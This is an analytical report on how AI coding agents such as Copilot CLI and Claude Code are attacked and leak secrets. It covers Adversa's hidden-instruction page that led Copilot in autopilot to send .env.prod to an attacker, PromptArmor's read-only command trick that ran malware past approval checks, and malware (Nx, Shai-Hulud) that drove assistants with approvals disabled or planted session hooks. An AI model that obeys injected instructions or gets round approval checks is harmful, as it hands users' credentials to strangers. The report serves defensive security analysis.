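*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test. The researchers asked Copilot CLI to read a page containing hidden instructions, disguised so that safety filters would not recognise them. Copilot followed the instructions, and the contents of a file called `.env.prod` reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. Such a file usually holds the passwords and keys for the live system that customers use, so leaking it is worse than leaking the passwords to a test database.

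This was a researchers' demonstration, and Heaton, a technology consultant writing at the end of October, mentions no fix.

Copilot CLI was in autopilot mode. Normally the agent waits for the user's next instruction after each response, but in autopilot it keeps working until it judges the task complete, hits a problem, reaches a step limit or the user interrupts it. GitHub (2026) recommends the mode for tasks that users trust Copilot to handle "end-to-end".

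Turning on autopilot doesn't by itself remove the approval checks. According to GitHub's guide *Allowing GitHub Copilot CLI to work autonomously*, a user who turns it on without having granted every permission sees a menu offering to enable all permissions, continue with limited ones, or cancel. The first option, marked "recommended", has the same effect as the `--yolo` option. With limited permissions, Copilot refuses any step that would need approval, so some tasks fail. On another help page, GitHub tells users to allow full permissions if the menu appears.

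Heaton does not say which choice Adversa made. By default, Copilot CLI can read files in the folder where it started, so opening a secrets file there would not have required approval, but sending the file to an unknown server should have. So Adversa had either granted the permission or found a way past the check. Granting it seems more likely because GitHub's menu recommends that option.

A developer can also end up in this position without deciding to trust a web page. Autopilot stays on by default after a task ends, and full permissions last for the session. Someone might turn both on to write tests for their own code, then an hour later ask Copilot to look something up on an unfamiliar site.

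### What a 50 percent success rate means

One model carried out the attack in 50 percent of attempts, and two others refused it. Heaton does not name the models or give the number of attempts, and without that number the results are hard to interpret. Five leaks in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 80 percent, while 50 in 100 would narrow the range to about 40 to 60 percent. Ten refusals in a row would not prove much either, because a model that carries out the attack one time in ten would produce them about a third of the time.

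If the true rate is 50 percent, a developer whose agent reads two such pages has a 75 percent chance of at least one leak. More generally, if each exposure causes a leak with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table also shows a milder hypothetical case, in which Copilot picks at random among three models for each exposure. One model leaks half the time and the other two always refuse, so the chance of a leak is one in six per exposure.

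| Exposures | Chance of at least one leak, vulnerable model every time | Chance of at least one leak, random choice of three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 75% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 42% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 84% |

These figures assume that the exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the next. That may be wrong, because whether the model obeys could depend on something that stays the same between sessions, such as the project's standing instructions or the way a developer words requests. In the extreme case, half of all developers would leak their secrets every time and the other half never would. The risk for a developer chosen at random would then be 50 percent, however many such pages the agent read.

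If 100 developers' agents each read the page once with the vulnerable model, an attacker can expect to get about 50 files, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

Copilot's Auto setting, which picks the model for the user, makes the risk harder for a developer to estimate. Adversa complains that a user with Auto on "does not choose, and does not see" which model they get. When GitHub (2026) brought Auto to Copilot CLI in April, it said that users could see which model Copilot had used and switch to a specific one at any time. Both statements could be true if the model's name appears only after the model has started work. That would be too late for a user whose file leaves within 28 seconds.

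Since July, Auto has chosen a model according to the task. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) reports that this uses tokens more efficiently with no loss of quality, because not every task needs an expensive model. Choosing by task also makes the random choice in the table less realistic. If Auto sends every request to summarise a web page to the same model, a developer will get the vulnerable model every time or never. Summarising a page is a simple task that might well go to a cheap model, but Heaton doesn't say whether the vulnerable model was cheap.

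### A read-only command that started another program

A developer who avoids autopilot relies on Copilot CLI's approval prompts. Prompting before every harmless step would be too disruptive, so Copilot skips the prompt for a built-in list of read-only commands, which are supposed to inspect things without changing them.

In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor found that one command on the list could start other programs. Its *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes a user who downloads an open-source project and asks Copilot for help with it. Injected instructions in the project's README tell Copilot to run the read-only command with a second command attached. Copilot's checker recognises the first command but misses the second, so it lets both run.

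The separate check on web addresses failed for the same reason. It looks for addresses in commands that are on a list of known network commands, and the checker had not detected one. Copilot downloaded malware and ran it without asking the user. PromptArmor had first confirmed that the protections were on by having Copilot make an ordinary web request, which produced an approval prompt.

This was also a researchers' demonstration, and the method worked only on macOS. It could have done more damage than Adversa's, because malware running under the developer's account can normally read any file the developer can, without using the model again. PromptArmor says it found other flaws, some affecting every operating system, but withheld the details because GitHub had not fixed them.

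Developers can forbid particular commands, and according to GitHub's configuration guide, a ban overrides any permission to use them. But PromptArmor warns that the bans it suggests would not block every command that could be abused this way. Guan made much the same objection to Anthropic's fix for its security reviewer.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 25 February, the day Copilot CLI became generally available, and GitHub closed the report the next day. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". It said it might make the feature stricter in future and paid no reward. PromptArmor's post does not mention a fix.

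Eight days later GitHub took a similar flaw far more seriously, rating its severity as high (7.5 out of 10) and fixing it in version 0.0.423. NVD's *CVE-2026-29783 Detail* describes how certain shell features could hide one command inside another that appeared to be read-only. It lists README files as one possible source of the malicious text and data theft as one possible result.

The entry does not mention PromptArmor, and the two methods differ, so the patch may not have stopped both. But in each case, a stranger's text could make Copilot run a program the user had not approved. GitHub may already have been working on the wider problem when PromptArmor's report arrived. That would explain why it called the issue "known", but not why it considered the risk insignificant.

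### What GitHub pays for

GitHub's bug bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, covers Copilot CLI. Flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code go to Microsoft's program instead. The GitHub program's rules are undated, but they are the clearest public account of which failures GitHub accepts responsibility for.

Steering Copilot's output earns nothing by itself, so a report has to show a concrete effect on security. GitHub lists three kinds that may qualify: gaining extra privileges or getting around an authorization rule or policy; exposing data across repositories or tenants (separate customers who share a service); and acting without a required confirmation or bypassing some other enforced control.

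GitHub also writes that "Copilot proposes; you decide". If a user accepts a change Copilot suggests to a script, or runs the result, GitHub considers the outcome the user's decision, even if a stranger's text led to the suggestion. To qualify for a reward, a researcher must show that Copilot made the change or ran the result without the confirmation that step normally requires.

The table applies the three kinds of effect to both tests.

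| Effect that may qualify | Adversa's web page | PromptArmor's README |
|---|---|---|
| Extra privileges, or a bypassed authorization rule or policy | Not if the user had enabled all permissions | Yes, the command got past the check on web addresses |
| Data exposed across tenants or repositories | Doubtful: a private file reached an outsider, but it came from the developer's own machine | Not shown: the test ran malware but did not report stolen data |
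| An action without a required confirmation | Not if the user had enabled all permissions | Yes, Copilot should have asked before downloading and running the program |

In Adversa's test, a secrets file left the machine, which goes beyond influencing Copilot's output. Whether GitHub followed its rules in rejecting the report depends on the permissions the tester chose. If the tester enabled all of them, Copilot had no confirmation left to request, and the rejection followed the rules. If the tester chose limited permissions, the theft bypassed a required confirmation and should have been eligible.

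Even in the first case, the principle that Copilot proposes and the user decides doesn't describe autopilot well. The user never saw a proposal to send `.env.prod` anywhere, because they had approved every later command in advance, including those a stranger would write.

GitHub's rules are stricter for its cloud agent. A report on that agent qualifies for a reward if it demonstrates access to another repository, or to secrets or network resources outside the agent's assignment. An attack that made the agent send a secret to an unknown server would therefore probably qualify. Copilot CLI has no assigned repository to limit it. The user sets its limits, and if the user removes them, a researcher loses most of the grounds for claiming a reward.

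PromptArmor's finding seems to meet the rule on confirmations almost exactly, but GitHub ruled it ineligible. GitHub may have changed the rules since February. It could also argue that the user had agreed to trust the downloaded folder, since Copilot CLI asks about this at the start of a session. But according to the message PromptArmor saw at that point, Copilot might run commands "with your permission", so a user who read it had good reason to expect to be asked before a command ran.

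### Consent to a page the user has not read

According to Heaton, GitHub's position on the Adversa test is that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. There is a reasonable case for this, since the user picked the page, turned on autopilot and kept live passwords where the agent could read them. GitHub's autopilot guide also tells users that they need to trust Copilot's decisions, and suggests considering a sandbox before granting wide permissions. On 7 October, GitHub (2026) made its local sandbox generally available. The sandbox can restrict the files, network connections and credentials that the agent's commands can use.

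GitHub also has a practical reason to exclude most injection reports. If it paid for every new wording that got past a model, it would pay repeatedly for the same weakness. GitHub can decline to pay for a report and still consider the behavior unsafe.

The researchers mainly argue that users cannot judge instructions they cannot see. In Adversa's case, the user could choose the page but had no practical way to notice the instructions, which the researchers had disguised even from filters. Developers often ask an agent to read a page so that they don't have to, so inspecting it first would defeat the purpose. Khan's attack on the cloud agent put maintainers in a similar position, because the malicious text appeared only after they had assigned the issue.

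Asking an agent to read something is also different from agreeing to the instructions it contains. GitHub acknowledges this in its post on prompt injection in VS Code, where it warns that an attack can even run code "without the user's explicit consent". That warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a user accepts the consequences by choosing a page for the agent to read.

Users also don't always know what they have approved. The autopilot guide warns that full permissions let Copilot alter and delete files, but it does not mention that a web page could make Copilot send them to a stranger. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November fix for a bug where approving an MCP server's tools could also approve shell commands. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reported that Claude Code has saved passwords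 inside approved commands, so an approval can also create a new place for secrets to leak from.

GitHub's argument justifies refusing Adversa a reward, at least if the tester had enabled all permissions. It is a weaker reason for leaving the product unchanged, because several of the choices that exposed the user were GitHub's. GitHub labelled full permissions "recommended", kept autopilot on between tasks and let Auto choose the model.

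If two of the models reliably refuse this attack, GitHub could have Auto use one of them whenever an agent with full permissions reads an outside page. An attacker might find wording that works on those models too, so GitHub would have to keep testing them. GitHub could also recommend full permissions only when the sandbox is on, which would limit what an attacker can steal even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Users can already make both choices themselves, but only if they know that the model and the sandbox matter before they ask Copilot to open the page.

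## Real attacks: poisoned packages, hijacked assistants and stolen tokens

Adversa's researchers tested their attack only on themselves. Criminals have also attacked developers who use coding assistants, stealing thousands of credentials since the summer of 2025. They mostly put malicious code in software that developers install, or used previously stolen tokens. In some of these attacks, an assistant carried out part of the theft. In others, the malware only changed an assistant's settings, or no assistant was involved.

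### Nx: malware that ran the victim's own assistants

Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects. Developers download it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages on npm.

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. In the malicious versions, this script searched the computer for GitHub and npm tokens, .env files, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It worked on macOS and Linux but stopped immediately on Windows, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*.

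The script also checked whether the developer had installed a command-line assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it started the assistant with the approval prompts switched off and told it to list sensitive files. The security company Snyk believes this technique was among the first of its kind. The malware then uploaded what it had found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. In an advisory reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the maintainers told users to check their account logs for a repository with "s1ngularity-repository" in its name.

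This meant the attacker did not have to run a server, but it also let anyone read the stolen data. The cloud security company Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, as BeyondMachines reports. On 28 August someone began using stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz counted more than 190 affected users and organizations and more than 3,000 repositories in this second wave. Wiz could not tell whether the same attacker was responsible, because the tokens had been public.

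The attacker had got in through a GitHub Actions workflow that Nx added on 21 August. The workflow had an injection flaw similar to the one in Codex's handling of branch names, except that the command went into a pull request title. Snyk reports that a malicious commit three days later changed a build workflow so that it sent Nx's npm publishing token to the attacker. According to Kaspersky, Nx patched the flaw but did not notice the theft until the attacker used the token.

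Snyk also estimates that Claude Code wrote the contribution that introduced the flaw. If so, an assistant helped cause the breach as well as exploit it. But programmers made this mistake long before they had assistants, and the contribution still went into the project.

The exposure lasted four hours according to Nx's own post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner), and just over five according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), written for the security company StepSecurity. Nx's VS Code extension had installed the malicious versions automatically, according to a timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, so some developers may have run the malware without choosing to update anything. Nx removed the automatic installation, required two-factor login for its packages and stopped relying on a stored publishing token.

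Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes the use of assistants as a form of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the machine. This can help a thief avoid detection, because security software may flag an unknown program that reads through a developer's files, whereas a coding assistant does that every day. A model might also recognise a password in a file with an unusual name.

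However, the malware was already running under the developer's account and could read the same files without an assistant. Many victims would not have had an assistant installed, and an installed one might have refused the prompt. GitHub tokens, which made the second wave possible, are usually stored in predictable places. The assistants may have widened the search, but the attacker could have stolen most of the valuable credentials without them.

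### Amazon Q: a prompt that failed to run

On 13 July 2025, six weeks before the Nx attack, an attacker added a prompt to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for VS Code with nearly one million installations. The prompt instructed the assistant to wipe data, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, then included the prompt in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

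The attacker had obtained a GitHub token with broader permissions than it should have had, which let them commit code to the repository. AWS's release process then picked up the change automatically, according to its security bulletin (AWS, 2025). BeyondMachines instead blames a poorly governed process for accepting pull requests from unknown contributors. AWS's account is more specific, and AWS had access to the logs.

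AWS was slower to admit that the code had reached users. It first said, in wording preserved in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification" and that end users were not affected. In the later bulletin, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. A syntax error prevented the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS revoked the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

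The attacker took no customer data, and the prompt was not designed to take any. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". That would explain why they chose a prompt that would attract attention.

Writing an attack as a prompt may help it get past a reviewer or scanner looking for destructive code. It also saves the attacker from writing separate code for each kind of file or cloud service. But anyone who can change an extension used by a million people can also add an ordinary credential stealer, which does not depend on a model following instructions. The more serious failure was that one token let a stranger put code into a release.

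### Cline: from an issue to a publishing token

Cline is a coding agent that runs in the terminal or an editor. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow that used an AI model to sort incoming issues. Adnan Khan, who had found the first serious flaw in Copilot's coding agent, later described how a stranger could use an issue to take control of Cline's releases. On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program.

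An issue-sorting bot doesn't need a publishing token, so the attacker needed a way to get from the bot's job to one that held the token. Socket, a security company, suspects cache poisoning, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database. GitHub Actions can keep downloaded packages in a cache so later jobs don't have to download them again. An attacker who gains control of a job with few secrets may be able to leave altered files in that cache. A release job that loads those files then runs the attacker's code while it holds the publishing token. Meged's attack on OpenAI's repository similarly moved between two runs through a shared folder.

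By February, Cline had removed the workflow but had not revoked the npm token it had exposed, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. Removing the workflow did not stop anyone who might already have copied the token from using it.

The unauthorized release went out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, according to Cline's post-mortem (quoted in skybrian, 2026). Cline had replaced it and revoked the token by 11:23 a.m., just under eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) gives 11:30 a.m. as the end of that period and reports that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

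The attacker's only change to the package was to add a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline therefore maintains that the release delivered "no malicious code". OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) includes an assessment by Amazon's scanner that the package did contain malicious code. Cline is right that OpenClaw is not malware, but the script installed it on people's computers without their consent. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer like the one in Nx.

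The confirmed theft was of Cline's own publishing token, and Cline reported no theft of user data. Khan has said the release was not part of his testing, and the attacker's identity is not public. Cline has since changed its publishing process so that GitHub Actions authenticates to npm for each release without a stored token.

This is the closest real counterpart to the demonstrations against agents in build jobs. The attack needed the model, because the attacker's text could do nothing until the model acted on it. But the Nx attacker had reached the same kind of token with commands in a pull request title, which an ordinary shell ran. An agent that reads issues gives strangers another way into a build job, but the theft that follows depends on the same weaknesses as in an attack without an agent.

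### A recommendation from a hijacked session

An assistant played a larger part in a theft at a software company. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, published the case in September 2026 without naming the company or the assistant, or saying when the attack happened. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026), an attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation.

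The attacker then used the session to install an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords and tokens, and stole GitHub OAuth tokens. Next they released Shai-Hulud, a worm that copies itself between repositories, into about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm stole secrets and the company's product source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's official packages, and a second infection began when another employee downloaded it.

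In this case the assistant gave the attacker a persuasive way to get malware installed, because developers often accept an assistant's package recommendations but might be more careful with a link in a stranger's email. Mandiant did not explain in its public account how the attacker took over the session. The attacker may have misled the model with injected text, which would be prompt injection, or may have controlled the session directly and been able to make it display anything, which would not.

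### Worms that restart with the assistant

Shai-Hulud has many variants, partly because someone published its source code in May 2026. WorkOS describes how an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used JavaScript package, on 4 August and released a worm from the same family. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this worm ChainDrop. It infected more than 400 packages with hundreds of millions of combined weekly downloads.

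ChainDrop starts when someone installs an infected package. It collects cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, private keys, .env files and the saved logins of AI coding tools. On a GitHub Actions runner, it also searches the memory of the program that runs the job, where it can find secrets that were never saved to disk. If it finds an npm token, it adds itself to every package the token's owner can publish. The packages still work, so their users have little reason to suspect them.

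The worm also adds start-up hooks to the repositories it can change, so everyone who downloads those repositories gets them. These settings run a command when a developer opens the project's folder in VS Code or starts a Claude Code session there. According to WorkOS, downloading an infected repository is harmless by itself, but opening it can start the malware even if the developer never installs a package.

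WorkOS describes both hooks as working, but Unit 42 found that in the version it analysed, the Claude Code hook looked for the main malware file in the wrong folder, so only the VS Code hook could start the theft. Unit 42 had decoded the whole program, so its finding is probably right for that version, but the attacker could easily fix the mistake.

Other attackers have used the same method. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes an earlier worm whose Claude Code hook ran before the user typed anything, with all the agent's permissions. In June 2026, a worm called Hades planted settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code, and reached 73 Microsoft repositories (Fogel, 2026, *Your agents answer to Hades*). Some of its hooks ran without asking the user. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* reports a separate campaign of five packages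 with names similar to real ones, which also ran again at each session.

The assistant's software runs the hook as a normal setting, so the attack doesn't depend on the model making a mistake. VS Code could already run commands when a folder was opened, and assistants have added more settings files where attackers can hide such commands. Developers are less likely to check these files than the project's code, and removing the infected package leaves them in place. The hooks therefore help an attacker keep access to a machine, but the malware already works without them.

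Vendors have found related weaknesses in their own products. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) discloses that commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically in Amazon Q's plugins if the user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it. AWS fixed this in version 1.65.0 of the underlying software. The bulletin does not describe a theft.

The number of ChainDrop victims is uncertain. Unit 42 detected it in the environments of 10 organizations or users. It also found 453 public repositories that matched ChainDrop's method of posting stolen data, but these belonged to only five accounts, which Unit 42 calls candidate victims. The Shai-Hulud family was still active in October, when an attacker added one of its worms to a release of the package tensorlake, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing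 Worm* (2026).

These worms also show that a thief hardly needs a model to find secrets. Unit 42 doesn't mention ChainDrop using one in its search, and The Hacker News reports that another Shai-Hulud variant checked 469 locations for credentials. Such a list takes time to write, but it works on every infected machine, even if the victim has no assistant.

Logins for AI tools have become worth stealing. Google found that a group it calls UNC6780 collects them and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

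### What a thief can do with a GitHub token

Since 15 September 2026, Wiz has tracked a campaign in which criminals use stolen GitHub tokens in bulk. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The victims range from people with personal projects to large companies.

GitHub does not display the secrets in a repository's build settings once a maintainer has saved them, so someone with a stolen token cannot simply read them there. GitHub does pass them to build jobs, so the Gheist tool adds a branch to each repository the token can change, with a workflow that prints the secrets into the job's log. The tool downloads the log and deletes the record of the run seconds later.

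GitHub hides secrets in logs only if they appear in their original form, so the workflow encodes them first, as Guan had Copilot do. The stolen data leaves through GitHub's own API, so a company cannot stop it by blocking an unfamiliar server.

One token can therefore yield passwords to many other systems. In some large organizations, the attackers copied private repositories before planting the workflow. Hours later, someone used the same organization's cloud credentials to list entries in AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing secrets. Zorz (2026) points out in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* that Wiz does not say how the credentials were obtained.

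Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks* describes several incidents in which thieves used GitHub personal access tokens with ordinary developer permissions to enter victims' cloud accounts. Companies often allow their repositories to deploy software to their cloud accounts, and the thieves exploited that access.

Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. This safeguard works against Gheist. Every public run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval, so the attackers' workflow never ran. The safeguard does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves, and Wiz found evidence that the workflows had run in both.

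The 13,500 branches include some on which GitHub stopped the attack, so the figure is not a count of thefts. But the gap in the safeguard is serious, because companies tend to keep the code for their production systems in private repositories, where the secrets are likely to be worth more.

No source links Gheist's tokens to coding assistants. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of them to infostealers and to earlier attacks on software suppliers, including the March compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. About two thirds of the affected accounts were no longer available on GitHub by 24 October, and the researchers think GitHub or the owners had probably responded. Other criminals were also using many of these accounts to distribute malware or obtain free computing power. Changing one exposed password may therefore not be enough, since several groups may have copied everything the token gave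 access to.

A larger campaign followed in November. The attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that the secret stealer ran in more than 1,800 repositories, about 3 percent of that total, though a low success rate matters little when attackers can automate the attempts.

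### Has anyone stolen data through Copilot?

None of these incident reports describes a confirmed theft through Copilot itself. Mandiant does not name the assistant in its case, so it could be Copilot or another product.

In May 2026, attackers stole about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after a poisoned VS Code extension compromised an employee's machine. They did not get in through Copilot. A group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility and offered the repositories for sale from $50,000, according to VentureBeat. GitHub said the group's claim was "directionally consistent" with its investigation.

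Accounts differ on which extension the attackers used. Attackers had also poisoned Nx Console, the extension that spread the Nx malware in 2025. According to Nx, quoted by The Stack, the malicious release collected GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and private keys. It could also take the contents of the user's 1Password password manager if a session was open. An extension with this much access to a developer's machine can read files directly, without tricking Copilot into reading them.

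Criminals have mostly left prompt injection to researchers, partly because a model may refuse injected instructions, whereas an installation script runs every time. Attempts include the hidden messages that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, but the two researchers did not establish that any had succeeded.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that Copilot's users have been safe, because a victim of CamoLeak would probably have noticed nothing. Victims of the Nx attack, by contrast, could find a new public repository in their accounts.

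## Secrets published without any attacker

Criminals have stolen thousands of credentials from developers, but developers and their assistants publish far more by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) during 2025. GitGuardian sells software that detects secrets, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

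The number of leaked secrets rose by 34 percent in a year, the largest increase GitGuardian has recorded. Public commits rose faster, by 43 percent to 1.94 billion, so the leak rate fell slightly, from about 15.7 secrets per 1,000 commits to about 14.8. The total grew because more people were writing more code, often with an assistant.

The size of the increase also depends on the counting method. GitGuardian originally counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024. It later recounted earlier years with a better filter for false alarms, and growth of 34 percent implies a revised 2024 figure of about 21.4 million. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the original count as a vendor's measurement rather than a census, and notes that detecting a secret does not prove that it worked.

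Published credentials can keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed valid in 2022, and more than 64 percent still gave access.

### Why Claude Code commits leaked more

GitGuardian found that 3.2 percent of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. GitGuardian describes the 1.5 percent as the share of commits containing a credential, but the number equals the year's secrets divided by the year's commits, which would count a commit with five keys five times.

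GitGuardian identified assisted commits from their metadata. Some agents commit under their own GitHub accounts, which GitGuardian matched against a list of known bots. Others leave the commit to the developer and add a "Co-Authored-By" line to the message, containing the tool maker's email address. The Claude Code figures are based on this line.

The line shows that Claude Code took part in a commit, but the developer may have typed the key. The method also misses assisted work without the line, such as a suggestion that a developer accepted in the editor and committed by hand. GitGuardian's "human-only" commits therefore probably include some code that a model wrote.

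In *Trust but Verify?*, university researchers Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala examined 4,022 pull requests by Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and other agents, and tried to establish who had introduced each secret they found. Of the 74 genuine secrets, people had introduced 50 and agents 24. The sample is small, but it suggests that a label on a commit or pull request is a poor guide to who leaked the key.

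GitGuardian's monthly figures complicate the comparison further.

| Commits | Secrets per 1,000 commits |
|---|---|
| All public commits, 2025 | 15 |
| With Claude Code, 2025 | 32 |
| With Claude Code, August 2025 (the peak) | 31 |
| Human-only, August 2025 | About 13 |
| With Claude Code, December 2025 | 13 |

These numbers are inconsistent, because a yearly average cannot exceed the highest month. The average should be well below the peak, since use of Claude Code grew so quickly that December supplied more than a quarter of the year's commits, at only 13 secrets per 1,000. Even if every other month had been as bad as August, the average for the year would have been about 26. GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy. Its claim that Claude Code commits leaked secrets at twice the normal rate holds for mid-2025, but its figure for the whole year is doubtful.

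Commit size might explain most of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. If twice as many lines contain twice as many secrets, a baseline of 15 per 1,000 becomes 30. By the end of the year, the two groups leaked at the same rate, and their commits were also similar in size according to one passage in GitGuardian's report. According to another passage, Claude Code commits remained larger, which would weaken this explanation.

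GitGuardian links the improvement to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. The rate had peaked in August, so the decline seems to have started before the release, though a better model may well have helped.

The kind of project could also affect how often keys leak. A new application may need keys for a database, a payment service and a model provider before it does anything useful, whereas a small repair to an old program needs none. GitGuardian found that leaked keys for Supabase, a hosted database service popular in AI projects, increased more than tenfold in a year. If people use Claude Code mainly to start new applications, their commits will contain more keys whether a person or Claude Code writes the code.

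Inexperience is another possible cause. The number of active developers on public GitHub grew by a third in 2025, and GitGuardian thinks many people now building software are not professional developers. A beginner may not know to keep keys out of the code. An assistant could still have contributed to such a leak, because the beginner may not have been able to build the application without it.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare secrets per line from the same developers on similar projects, with and without Claude Code. GitGuardian did not do this. Its blog cautions against treating the gap as "a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept and upload. Developers do make those decisions, but one who lets an agent prepare a large commit may not read all of it.

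### Keys in an assistant's configuration files

Coding assistants have added new files to projects, and some of these files have a place for a key. To connect an assistant to an MCP server, a developer edits a configuration file to include the command that starts the server and, often, the credential it needs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88 percent needed credentials. More than half relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth, which avoids copying a key into a file.

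GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8 percent, worked when it detected them.

GitGuardian partly blames the official setup guides. The instructions for several popular servers put the key directly in the configuration file, and examples for the Postgres database include a full connection address with the username and password. A developer who follows such a guide and then commits the whole project publishes the key, even if the assistant makes no mistake.

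Secrets also turn up in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which tell an agent about a project's conventions. Radware's *The New .env* describes a recurring troubleshooting note about an "API key invalid" error. The note marks a placeholder key as the problem, so someone may write the real key in its place. The agent sends any key in an instruction file to the model's provider in every session, and anyone who opens the repository can also read it.

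### An approval that saves the password

Developers know about the keys they put in configuration files, but Claude Code has also saved passwords in a file that many of its users never open. The security company Apiiro measured the result in November 2026.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database. Claude Code finds the password in the project's settings and proposes a command that begins `PGPASSWORD=moon7 psql`, which supplies the password and opens the database. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".

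Claude Code then records what it may run without asking. Sometimes it saves a general pattern, but often it saves the entire command word for word, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). The record is stored in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder, including any password in the saved command.

Anthropic's *settings reference* distinguishes this local file from `.claude/settings.json`, which belongs to the project. Claude Code tries to keep the local file private by adding it to a list of files that Git ignores everywhere on that computer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives three situations in which this fails:

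- The folder becomes a Git repository only after Claude Code has created the file.
- Someone copies the project to another computer, whose ignore list lacks the entry.
- Someone has already committed the file. Git keeps tracking it regardless of the list, so later commits can include each new approval.

Claude Code could have added the file to the project's own ignore list, which travels with the repository, but it does not.

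The Hacker News reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the local file on public GitHub. About 1.1 percent of them, or 1,122, contained at least one secret. These held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon keys. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 from Git history, shared settings files and chat transcripts that developers had stored in their repositories. The total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, which Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) also reports.

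According to Cornelißen, one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. These files grow as developers approve more commands, so regular users face a higher risk than the 1.1 percent average.

These were real leaks. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. The researchers also found the owner's password for a database of medical records and a database vendor's administrator key. Half of the affected repositories had exposed a secret for at least 217 days. Deleting the file would not undo the leak, so the owner has to replace the exposed secret.

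Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code automatically tells Git to ignore the file, so people must have created and committed these copies by hand. But in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. This shows that Claude Code was often involved, though not that Claude chose to include the file, since the developer may have told it to commit everything. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code's instructions for making commits include a warning about `.env` files but no mention of its own settings file.

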